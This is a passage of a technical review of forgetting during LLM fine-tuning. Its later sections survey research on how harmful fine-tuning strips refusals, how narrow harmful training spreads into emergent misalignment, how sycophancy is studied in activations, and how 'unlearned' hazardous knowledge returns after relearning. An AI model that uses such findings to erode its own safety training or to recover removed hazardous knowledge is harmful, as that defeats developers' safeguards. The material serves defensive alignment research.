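*Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (Siddika, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where two tasks need the same weights. Updating these weights can overwrite what the network learned for the old task, while freezing them limits what it can learn for the new one. The paper's method, SETA, divides one type of attention matrix into square blocks and selects the blocks with the largest gradients for each task. If a new task selects a block that an earlier task has used, SETA checks whether the two tasks use similar input directions and whether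 the earlier task's change to the block also helps the new task. If so, the tasks share the block, and a penalty limits how much it can change. Otherwise, SETA freezes the old version and trains a separate copy for the new task. Learned gates decide how strongly each version contributes for each token.

The team trained three models on a sequence of eight tasks, which included summarising meetings, completing Python code and answering science questions. In the table, forgetting is the average drop in score on the first seven tasks by the end of the sequence. The score after learning can be calculated from the other two columns.

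| Model | Method | Average score right after learning | Forgetting | Final average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | LoRA in sequence | 52.7 | 8.0 | 45.7 |
| | O-LoRA | 53.8 | 9.9 | 45.1 |
| | SETA | 50.1 | 2.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | LoRA in sequence | 50.5 | 9.7 | 42.0 |
| | O-LoRA | 50.6 | 11.8 | 40.3 |
| | SETA | 49.8 | 2.2 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | LoRA in sequence | 57.7 | 12.3 | 46.9 |
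| | O-LoRA | 57.5 | 9.1 | 49.5 |
| | SETA | 55.9 | 1.3 | 54.7 |

O-LoRA forgot more than plain LoRA on two of the three models, although with two runs per method these differences could be noise. SETA forgot much less than either, but it learned each task slightly less well than plain LoRA, by 0.7 to 2.6 points. Because SETA resolves conflicts by storing extra copies of the weights, its success doesn't show that the original matrices had enough free directions for all eight tasks.

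A penalty can offer a compromise between updating and freezing. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) estimates curvature on data that represents the older abilities and penalises LoRA updates along directions of high curvature, much as the formula ½*d*ᵀH*d* suggests. This reduced forgetting by about 4 percentage points compared with plain LoRA. Stronger penalties reduced it further, but the model then learned less, or learned more slowly. Estimating the curvature from a broader mix of data also helped.

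Some new skills seem to need few of the weights that older skills rely on. In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that respond to only one or a few of 12 languages, such as Welsh or Georgian. They then trained only the weights attached to a language's neurons, between 0.18% and 0.92% of the model. This improved performance in the target languages more than full fine-tuning or LoRA did, while the average score on general benchmarks fell only from 63.1 to 63.0. Training an equally large random set of neurons preserved general ability less well, so the result depended on which weights were trained as well as how many. A neuron that barely activates on English text contributes little to the model's output on that text, so changing its outgoing weights should do little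 harm.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine both approaches in a narrower application in *Unifying Search and Recommendation in LLMs via Gradient Multi-Subspace Tuning*. They split the gradients for search and recommendation into shared and task-specific subspaces, then remove the part of each update that lies in the main directions of general text.

### Low-rank and full-rank training

If general skill occupied a few directions, a low-rank update might miss most of them and cause less forgetting. The largest early comparison gives this idea mixed support. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. They measured forgetting by averaging scores on three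 multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and school science.

| Training data | Method | Best score on new skill | General score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Full fine-tuning | 26.3% | 54.5% |
| Code | LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Full fine-tuning | 29.3% | 61.3% |
| Mathematics | LoRA, rank 256 | 20.3% | 61.6% |

On code, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning, which seemed to forget more even at equal coding scores. On mathematics, full fine-tuning learned much more than LoRA and forgot hardly any more. The mathematical pages are largely ordinary English sentences, so training on them probably moved the model less far from its original training data. How much a model forgets therefore depends on what it learns as well as on how many directions it can use.

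The researchers also measured the rank of the weight changes from full fine-tuning on code. After only 250 million tokens, the number of directions needed to capture 90% of a weight change's energy was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it grew with further training. The MLP matrices had higher ranks than the attention matrices, and the middle layers had higher ranks than the first and last.

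The new skill may need fewer directions than the high rank of the change suggests. In one 4,096-by-4,096 attention matrix, about 2,000 directions held 90% of the pretrained matrix's energy, and the change from fine-tuning had a similar spectrum. A matrix of independent random numbers would need about 2,100. By this measure, the change is spread about as evenly as noise, and a few useful directions could be hidden in it. Biderman and colleagues caution that low-rank solutions may exist even though full fine-tuning does not usually find them.

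### New singular directions in LoRA models

Shuttleworth and colleagues found one way LoRA causes forgetting. They compared the ten largest singular directions of each fine-tuned matrix with all the singular directions of the pretrained one. After full fine-tuning, nearly every direction still had a close match. After LoRA training, some directions, which they call "intruder dimensions", had a low cosine with every pretrained direction. The singular directions of a full-rank pretrained matrix span the whole space, so an intruder dimension is still a combination of them. It can have a low cosine with each one if it mixes many of them, because a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

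In RoBERTa, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting across learning rates and training lengths. In Llama-2-7B, the correlation was weaker, at 0.59. The number of intruders was not significantly related to accuracy on the new task in either model.

To test whether intruders cause the forgetting, the researchers reduced the singular value of the largest intruder in each matrix and left everything else unchanged. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing these singular values to 30% of their original size undid 33.3% of the forgetting, and accuracy on the new task fell by only 0.1%. Shrinking pretrained directions with similar singular values made the forgetting worse. The experiment is good evidence that intruders cause part of the forgetting.

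In the forgetting experiments, weakening some of the ten largest singular directions in a matrix improved general performance. This complicates the finding from the deletion experiments that a model depends on its largest singular directions. A direction with a large singular value strongly affects the output, but that effect can help or harm performance.

On single tasks, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both learned the task equally well. But when RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in sequence, with each adapter merged into the weights before the next task, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Each task added new intruder dimensions, and the lowest-rank adapters, which added the most, also forgot the most. A low-rank change can evidently do more damage than a high-rank one if it is large along a few badly placed directions.

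*Least but not Last* (2026) initializes adapters from different parts of the pretrained matrix's singular value decomposition and finds that directions with intermediate singular values give a better balance between learning and forgetting.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning typically causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with both methods on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. As the new skill improved, the average score on six unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly level with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The fall was sharpest for mathematics, where even small gains came with a large loss.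 A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model showed the same difference between the methods.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's. The team measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5, the second 0.1, and wrong answers 0.4 in total. Reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers that the model already produces, so in an idealised case it ends at 0.83 and 0.17. Supervised training on data that always contains the second answer ends at 0 and 1. Both models are now always right, but their KL divergence from the original is 0.51 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. (This version of the measure weights each answer by the new model's probabilities.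 The version that predicted forgetting best uses the original model's.)

To compare possible predictors, the researchers built a small test in which a network trained on digits and clothing images then had to learn only whether digits were odd or even. They measured how well each quantity predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing:

| Quantity | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
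| Weight change, weighted by curvature on the old task | 0.58 |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Change in activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

In the language models, KL divergence explained 0.71 of the variation. Rank was no help, because every training method produced full-rank changes.

The second row is close to the formula ½*d*ᵀH*d*, so its weak result suggests that the formula predicts forgetting poorly in practice. This is probably because the formula holds only for small weight changes, and these networks' weights moved far from where the team measured the curvature.

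For small weight changes *d*, the two approaches are linked because the KL divergence on task B is roughly ½*d*ᵀF*d*, where F is the Fisher information on B's inputs. If this quantity predicts damage to task A, the outputs on A and B are probably sensitive to many of the same weight directions. However, larger weight changes could increase both the KL divergence and the damage without any special overlap between those directions.

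Shenfeld and colleagues also tested why reinforcement learning moves the outputs less than supervised fine-tuning does. The important factor seems to be that the model learns from its own answers, not that it uses wrong answers as negative examples. On the chemistry task, a version that learned only from the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, even though it lacked the negative examples that let GRPO cancel out whatever the answers have in common. A method that used negative examples from another source forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

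The training method may not matter much. In the digit test, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The team cannot yet explain how a shift in outputs on a new task damages old abilities. The language-model results come from a single 3-billion-parameter model.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across about a dozen published models, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the stored weights exactly unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Most of this is due to rounding. The usual number format can't store a change much smaller than 0.004 to a weight near 1, but it can store changes over a hundred times smaller to a weight near 0.01. Shenfeld's team found that training in a more precise format no longer left weights unchanged and had no effect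 on performance.

The researchers rebuilt each pretrained matrix from its top singular directions and labelled the largest entries of the result "principal weights". Reinforcement learning visibly changed these weights less often than chance would predict. It also barely rotated the top singular directions, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more, even in a pair of 14-billion-parameter models with similar mathematics scores. Rounding may explain part of the result for principal weights, because they tend to be large. Rounding can't as easily explain a further experiment, in which training only the principal half of the weights gave the worst results. Training the non-principal weights along with the small ones, about 70% of the model, closely matched full training.

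The team argues that each step of reinforcement learning can change the outputs only slightly, which steers training away from steep directions. To show that the pretrained weights guide this process, they rotated some matrices without changing the model's function. Separate runs then no longer changed the same individual weights in those layers. But such a rotation only expresses the same directions in new coordinates, without changing the singular values or curvatures. Runs that followed the same directions as before would therefore also change different individual weights, so the experiment can't show that curvature guides training. The team used principal weights only as a substitute for steep directions, because measuring curvature directly would take too much computation.

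The two studies together do not establish that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it avoids the directions that hold general skill. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues did not measure forgetting, and the LoRA results are evidence against such a simple explanation, since full fine-tuning preserved the top singular directions better than LoRA but usually caused more forgetting on a single task.

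### Sensitivity and storage

These experiments show that general performance is sensitive to some directions, but not that general skill is stored in them. For example, a weight change that raised the logit of the word "the" for every input would, if large enough, ruin the model's performance on every benchmark. The direction of that change would have very high curvature, and a method that protected it would prevent a lot of forgetting, even though the direction would hold none of the model's grammar, facts or arithmetic.

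Projection methods could also succeed if skills were spread over many directions. Saha's method may have to protect thousands of input patterns, and each rules out thousands of weight changes. To support the claim that skills are stored in a few directions, an experiment would have to protect only a few directions, show that most of the forgetting disappears, and compare the result with protecting the same number of other directions. The weight changes would also have to be the same size in both cases, since any restriction that makes the weights change less is likely to reduce forgetting.

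### Erased or suppressed skills

A drop in a benchmark score can mean that the model has lost the ability or that it has only stopped using it. Suppose a model computes (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*x*, with *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 0, and training on a new task changes its output to 5*x*. Training could do this by raising *w*₁ to 5, which erases the old value, or by raising *w*₂ to 3, in which case setting *w*₂ back to 0 restores the old behaviour. The two resulting models give identical outputs, so we can distinguish them only by a further intervention.

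The intruder experiment is such an intervention. Shrinking one direction per matrix reversed a third of the forgetting without retraining on old data, so the model must still have contained what it needed for that part of its old performance. What it needed for the rest may have been erased, or may be suppressed by directions the team didn't shrink.

LoRA makes suppression especially likely because the pretrained matrix stays frozen. Anyone who still has the adapter can remove it, which restores every old ability but loses the new one. The experiment shows that much of the old performance can return while nearly all of the new skill remains.

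Full fine-tuning may be different because it produces almost no intruders, which leaves no obvious direction to shrink. A fully fine-tuned model could still have suppressed skills, and one way to test this would be to retrain it briefly on a few old tasks. If abilities that the retraining data did not cover also came back, the model must have kept them. Biderman's code models would be good candidates, since their general abilities declined the most and the team has published the weights.

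## Tests of whether safe behaviour has weight directions of its own

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning often weakens the refusals, even when the new data is harmless. If safe behaviour had its own subspace of weight directions, developers could lock that subspace during later training while the rest of the model keeps learning. Several research groups have reported that safety lies in a small set of directions, and some have built defences on this idea. The broadest test so far found no such subspace among the obvious candidates, but other experiments have changed safety and general ability fairly independently.

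### Building a candidate safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues used published pairs of models. The base model in each pair has had only pretraining, while the aligned model has also learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each weight matrix, the team:

1. subtracts the base weights from the aligned weights to get the alignment update;
2. computes the singular value decomposition of this update and keeps the top *k* output-side directions as the columns of U;
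3. fine-tunes the aligned model on a new task, which gives a second update, D;
4. splits D into UUᵀD, which lies inside the candidate subspace, and D − UUᵀD, which lies outside it;
5. adds one of the two parts to the aligned weights and tests the resulting model.

The number of directions ranged from 1% to 99% of the matrix's smaller dimension. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, 1% is 40 directions and 25% is 1,024. The team used randomly chosen singular directions of the alignment update and directions from a random matrix as controls.

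An alignment update reflects training in following instructions as well as in safety, so the researchers built a second set of candidates by fine-tuning base models only on safe answers. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, this training lowered the score of Llama 2 7B only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the published aligned model scores 1.74. The second set is therefore weak evidence about where thorough safety training changes the weights.

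### Keeping or removing the candidate directions

The team fine-tuned five aligned models on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update inside the candidate subspace. With a quarter of the directions, the results were:

| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Top quarter | Random quarter | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 47% | 53% | 50% | 61% |
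| | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 61% | 64% | 63% | 72% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.55 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 74% | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mathematics | 13% | 21% | 16% | 36% |
| | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mathematics | 20% | 24% | 23% | 30% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 3.41 |

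The top and random directions held the same share of each update's energy, so neither kind of fine-tuning was concentrated in the top alignment directions. But the same amount of energy usually had more effect along the top directions, on mathematics as well as on harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions of general learning, along which almost any weight change strongly affects behaviour. As described, they resemble the high-curvature directions of earlier sections, although the team did not measure curvature.

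The advantage of the top quarter of directions over the random quarter was about twice as large for harmful learning as for mathematics. Averaged over the five models, the top quarter reproduced 37% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 17% for the random quarter, and 29% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 19%. The estimate is rough, since the largest Qwen model gained only 7 points in mathematics.

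The next experiment gives little support for this difference. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, the advantage of the top directions shrank to a few points for both measures. They also tried removing the top directions from the mixed update, as a defence would, but this reduced mathematics performance along with harmfulness. Mathematics performance fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate, so the candidate subspace was a worse filter than a random one.

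Keeping the top 1% of directions had almost no effect in either case, raising mathematics scores by at most 3 points and harmfulness scores by at most 0.09.

These experiments project only the new update and leave the aligned weights intact. In the two models the team checked, MMLU scores stayed within about a point at every setting. So the "general learning" that the team found entangled with safety is the learning of a new skill. The experiments don't test whether safety shares directions with the general skill the model already had.

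### Comparing updates and activations

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace outside the top alignment directions by measuring how much the main subspaces of different updates overlap. If safety had its own subspace, the team expected the alignment and harmful fine-tuning updates to overlap most, since they change safety in opposite ways. All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but the strongest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful updates in the aligned models, and between the mathematics and safety updates in the models the team safety-trained itself.

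The result for aligned models may have a simpler explanation. The mathematics and harmful updates start from the same weights and use the same training settings, while the alignment update comes from a company's much longer training run. As with the adapters discussed earlier, updates with the same starting point could overlap even if they share no skill. This explanation works less well for the safety-trained models, because the team did the safety training itself.

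The last experiment compared activations on three sets of 5,000 prompts, one mathematical and two harmful. Activations on the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those on the mathematics set. But the comparison covers many directions at once, so it could miss a single direction that controls refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues accept earlier evidence that such directions exist in particular models, but they dispute that these form a stable, safety-specific subspace that survives further training.

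The weight results also held with a different safety-training method and when the researchers projected single layers. The two models they checked for excessive refusal refused only about 3–6% of harmless questions after projection, so excessive refusal doesn't explain the changes in harmfulness.

### Protecting general ability during safety training

Sun and colleagues address the opposite problem, that safety training can damage general ability. Their method, OGPSA (Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment), applies the orthogonal gradient method from the previous section to safety training. Every few steps, it computes the average gradient on each of a few small sets of general data and drops any gradient that nearly duplicates the others. It then removes the part of each safety gradient that lies in the span of the remaining gradients, the "general-capability subspace".

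In the main experiments, this subspace came from one dataset about helpfulness and one about truthfulness, so it had at most two dimensions in a space of 7 or 8 billion. Two random directions would make no measurable difference, so any benefit depends on the safety gradient having a substantial component along the chosen directions.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples. They used supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers. Averaging their individual test scores gives:

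| Model | Training | Safety (four tests) | General ability (six tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| | Standard safety training | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| | With LoRA | 80.1 | 32.8 |
| | With general data mixed in | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| | With OGPSA | 80.0 | 47.9 |
| Qwen | None | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| | Standard safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| | With LoRA | 89.2 | 42.9 |
| | With general data mixed in | 73.7 | 54.1 |
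| | With OGPSA | 87.8 | 55.0 |

OGPSA avoided more than three quarters of the loss in general ability on Llama and more than 60% on Qwen, with almost no reduction in average safety. Much of the benefit was in instruction following, where the score after safety training rose from 43% to 58% on Llama and from 52% to 64% on Qwen. Training with LoRA reduced general ability far more than standard training did, so restricting the rank of an update did not protect older skills in these tests.

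Sun and colleagues summarise their results as an "average gain" over the original model. OGPSA raised this gain from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama and from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen. The measure averages relative changes, so tests with very low scores influence it heavily. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Llama scored 0.28% after standard training and 3.28% with OGPSA. This 3-point difference accounts for all of OGPSA's advantage in average gain on Llama, and a similar difference accounts for most of it on Qwen, so the plain averages are a better guide.

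The choice of reference data affected which abilities the method protected. In DPO training on Qwen, the truthfulness gradient alone preserved SimpleQA performance better than the helpfulness gradient alone (3.17% compared with 1.94%), while the helpfulness gradient gave a better score on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Two gradients can evidently protect some abilities, but they do not cover all general skills.

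The directions also became outdated. When the researchers computed them only once, the SimpleQA score was 1.50%, about the same as without projection. Recomputing them every five steps raised the score to 3.35%, but the MMLU score was slightly higher without the updates.

In DPO training alone, OGPSA raised Qwen's average safety score from 72.6 to 78.9, and this result remains unexplained. To first order, removing part of the safety gradient should slow safety learning, so either the projection helped in some other way or the difference was partly noise.

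### Whether the two results conflict

Suppose the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the gradient on general text is (1, 0). The two overlap, so they do not occupy separate directions. OGPSA would remove the first component and train along (0, 4), which keeps 64% of the safety gradient's squared length and leaves the general loss unchanged to first order. The method needs only a direction that improves safety without hurting performance on the reference data. It fails completely only if the safety gradient lies entirely inside the protected subspace.

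The defence that Ponkshe and colleagues tested requires much more than OGPSA does, because it needs a subspace that contains most of what makes an update harmful and little of what makes it useful. Such a subspace may not exist even if OGPSA works, so the two sets of results are compatible.

Ponkshe and colleagues also draw a broader conclusion, that projection is unlikely to suppress harmfulness without a comparable loss of usefulness. Their removal experiments support this only for subspaces built from alignment and safety updates. Another method can separate the two quite well. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, took models that had lost their refusals through harmful fine-tuning and trained them further on one example of a refusal. The share of harmful requests that succeeded was:

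| Model | Originally | After harmful fine-tuning | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

In models that had learned mathematics along with the harmful behaviour, the repair changed mathematics accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Harmful behaviour can therefore be removed with almost no effect on a useful skill learned in the same training. One short example can't teach a model which of hundreds of different requests to refuse, so harmful fine-tuning had probably suppressed this ability rather than erased it.

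Zhang and colleagues attribute the repair to a low-rank safety gradient whose main directions are nearly opposite to those of the harmful gradient. Low rank is unsurprising for a single short example, since each token adds at most one direction. Opposite gradients are also plausible if one raises the probability of refusal and the other lowers it. Both properties could occur without a subspace used only for safety. The tests of usefulness also don't measure whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

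### Drift during later training

Developers might instead find the directions in which weight changes most affect refusals, and check that later training avoids them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this approach can fail because the gradient changes direction as the weights change.

Suppose a model has two weights, *x* and *y*, that both start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −*x* + *xy*, and damage to safety is 50*y*², so only *y* matters for safety. The first gradient is (−1, 0), which has no component along *y* and looks harmless. But after a short training time *t*, *x* has grown to about *t*, and the gradient has a component of about *t* along *y*. By then *y* has drifted to about −*t*²/2 and the damage is about 12.5*t*⁴, so doubling the length of training multiplies the damage by about 16.

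Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the early part of training. It applies when safety is sensitive to changes along a few weight directions, the first gradient has little component along them, and the curvature of the new task's loss bends the training path towards them. The damage to safety then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time.

The theorem shows that one check at the start isn't enough, but it describes unconstrained training. In the example, removing the *y* component at every step would keep *y* at zero. In a real network, the sensitive directions also rotate, so a defence would have to keep recomputing them, as OGPSA does with its reference gradients. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that continuously updated projections could avoid the problem.

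Their evidence that safety is sensitive to only a few directions is limited. They estimated the Fisher information matrix from 100 safe answers and found that its eigenvalues fell steeply. With one gradient per answer, the estimated matrix has a rank of at most 100 whatever the answers contain. Ordinary text might also produce a steep fall, so the pattern may not be specific to safety.

The team also scored how strongly each fine-tuning update changed the model along these directions. The score separated most harmful datasets from the harmless ones after full fine-tuning, but less well after LoRA fine-tuning. The score grows with the squared size of the weight change, so a harmful dataset could score high just because it changed the model more.

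These findings are compatible with those of Ponkshe and colleagues, because refusals could be very sensitive to a few directions that many other behaviours also depend on.

### Side effects between kinds of refusal

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, used activations rather than weights to examine whether one kind of refusal can change without the others. For each of five categories of request, such as copyright, sexual content and deception, they compared a model's activations when the instructions favoured compliance and when they favoured refusal. The two main directions of the difference formed the category's subspace.

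They then removed one category's subspace while the model ran, and measured the change in the log-odds of refusing. A change of 4 multiplies or divides the odds by about 55. The average sizes of the changes were:

| Model | Same category | Other categories | After removing a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

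Removing a category's subspace affected other categories almost as much as its own. The random control is a weak comparison because two random directions contain almost none of the activations' energy. Using more directions made the intervention less selective. In one layer of Gemma, using one direction changed its own category by 2.1 and the others by 1.2, while using three changed its own category by 4.2 and the others by 5.1.

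The side effects were also asymmetric. On a second set of requests covering eight categories, removing Gemma's subspace for sexual content lowered the log-odds of refusal by 3.7 to 4.2 in every category, while removing its subspace for illegal goods changed them by at most 0.3 in any category.

Sharma and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by how closely each subspace aligns with the directions that control whether the model refuses or complies. The nearly equal effects across all eight categories fit this explanation well. The subspace for sexual content seems to include a general refusal direction that the subspace for illegal goods mostly lacks. The overlap between two categories' subspaces predicted the size of the side effect less well, with correlations of only 0.16 to 0.43.

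The team found a similar pattern for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, across topics such as history and mathematics. In both cases, the side effects were on other varieties of the same behaviour. A developer therefore can't easily switch off one kind of refusal by removing its main activation directions without affecting other kinds. These results are not evidence that refusal shares its directions with sycophancy or with general skill.

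### Why narrow harmful training can spread

A model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one area, such as medicine, can start giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) proposed that training tends to find a general solution because it is more efficient and stable than one confined to the training subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) summarises this argument as broad misalignment being easier to induce than narrow misalignment.

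A model with two weights, *g* and *m*, illustrates what efficiency could mean here. Suppose both weights start at 0, and harmfulness is 2*g* + *m* on medical questions and 2*g* on all others. Training on medical questions then raises their harmfulness to 1. The gradient is proportional to (2, 1), so training ends at *g* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.2. Harmfulness on other questions is now 0.8, although none were in the training data. The narrow solution, *g* = 0 and *m* = 1, fits the training data equally well but is more than twice as far from the starting weights.

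Other evidence is consistent with a general solution that is hard to avoid. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compares 29 learning-rate schedules for one model and one training subject. None of them gave better behaviour on other subjects without a higher training loss.

How general the solution is depends on the training data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues had found that models with different harmful training sets shared a similar misalignment direction in their activations, mostly with cosines above 0.8. Li and colleagues extended the comparison to data in other formats:

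| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |

The direction for medical advice was more similar to the direction for an unrelated subject in a conversational format than to the direction for the same advice written as code. Format therefore seems to matter at least as much as content, as it did for the gradients Kim's team compared across benchmarks. Changing only the format also roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average.

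Li and colleagues could partly predict where misalignment would spread. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful for questions whose activations in the original model were closer to the average of the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. They averaged groups of up to 20 questions and used the best layer for each model, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate.

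Removing a misalignment direction found in one model can also make another model more misaligned. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

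## Removing hazardous knowledge without damaging general skills

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge. Developers choose a forget set, such as texts about dangerous pathogens, and a retain set, on which the model must keep performing well. Unlearning originally meant undoing the influence of particular training data, but as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes, exact guarantees are usually infeasible for language models, so researchers rely on benchmarks. The best recent methods weaken the dominant gradient directions before changing the weights. They remove specific facts with little damage to general skills but have less effect on broader tendencies.

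### The two usual failures

The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to raise its loss on hazardous text. Another common method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random vector and keeps its activations on other text close to the original. Both methods tend to lower general ability, and the knowledge tends to return after further training. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found both problems with RMU and another method, LLMU. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the models' original performance on hazardous questions.

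Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost and tested them on the others. The facts were independent, such as the years of unrelated historical events, so the models couldn't learn the tested facts from the retraining data. Any facts they recovered must still have been in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, the models regained at least 88% of their original accuracy with every unlearning method tested. Guessing on four-option questions would score 25%, which is only about 40% of an original accuracy of 64%, so the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

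### Disruption Masking and CIR

Many methods damage the model and then train on the retain set to repair it. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Disruption Masking, which is meant to avoid the damage by changing a weight only if its unlearning gradient has the same sign as its gradient on the retain set.

Suppose the unlearning gradient for three weights is (3, −2, 1) and the retain gradient is (1, 4, 2). Their dot product is −3, so a step against the unlearning gradient would raise the retain loss. Masking changes the unlearning gradient to (3, 0, 1), and the dot product becomes 5, so the step lowers the retain loss to first order. The orthogonal projection used to limit forgetting would only bring the dot product to zero. In the team's progress report, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* (2025), projection helped but masking worked better.

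The full MUDMAN method also normalises the gradients and computes them on a copy of the model that has relearned the unwanted material. On models with up to about 1 billion parameters, it outperformed the earlier method TAR by 40% after relearning, and masking accounted for most of the improvement. But a reader of the progress report called the drop in accuracy on hazardous questions surprisingly weak, and one of the researchers agreed, mainly blaming a lack of selectivity.

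Harmless facts illustrate the problem. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, computed the gradient for unlearning that Paris is the capital of France. Its cosine similarity was 0.84 with the gradient for the capital of Spain, but only about 0.1 with gradients for facts of a different form, such as which element salt contains. As the product rule in the first section implies, sentences with similar inputs have overlapping gradients, so much of the unlearning step would weaken whatever the model uses to complete any sentence about capitals.

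Masking single weights only partly solves this, because the interference runs along whole rows and columns of the weight matrix. In an example with the same fact, masking rows and columns reduced the damage to another fact from 33% to 5% of the intended effect. CIR applies this idea to principal components. It removes the mean and the top components from each layer's input activations and output gradients, then multiplies what remains to get the weight change. The main experiments removed 24 activation components and 36 gradient components.

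Sondej and Yang also compared the damage done by each of 50 unlearning runs with how well its effects lasted. Relearning mostly reversed the unlearning that took place after the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, while earlier unlearning survived. They found this threshold by trial and error, so it may not apply to other models.

CIR lowered accuracy after relearning 30 to 80 times as much as the best competing method did. These ratios are so large partly because the competing methods had almost no lasting effect.

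### What the dominant components contain

In June 2026, Sondej and colleagues developed the idea into RepSelect and examined more closely why earlier methods fail. They computed the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on a biology forget set and measured how much the activations on ordinary biology text vary along them.

The paper reports that the top 50 components account for 36.4% of the variance on the retain set, but its more detailed breakdown implies that they account for only about 10% of the total variance. The 36.4% figure matches their share of the variance within the 400 components analysed. A 10% share is still about eight times what 50 of 4,096 directions would account for by chance.

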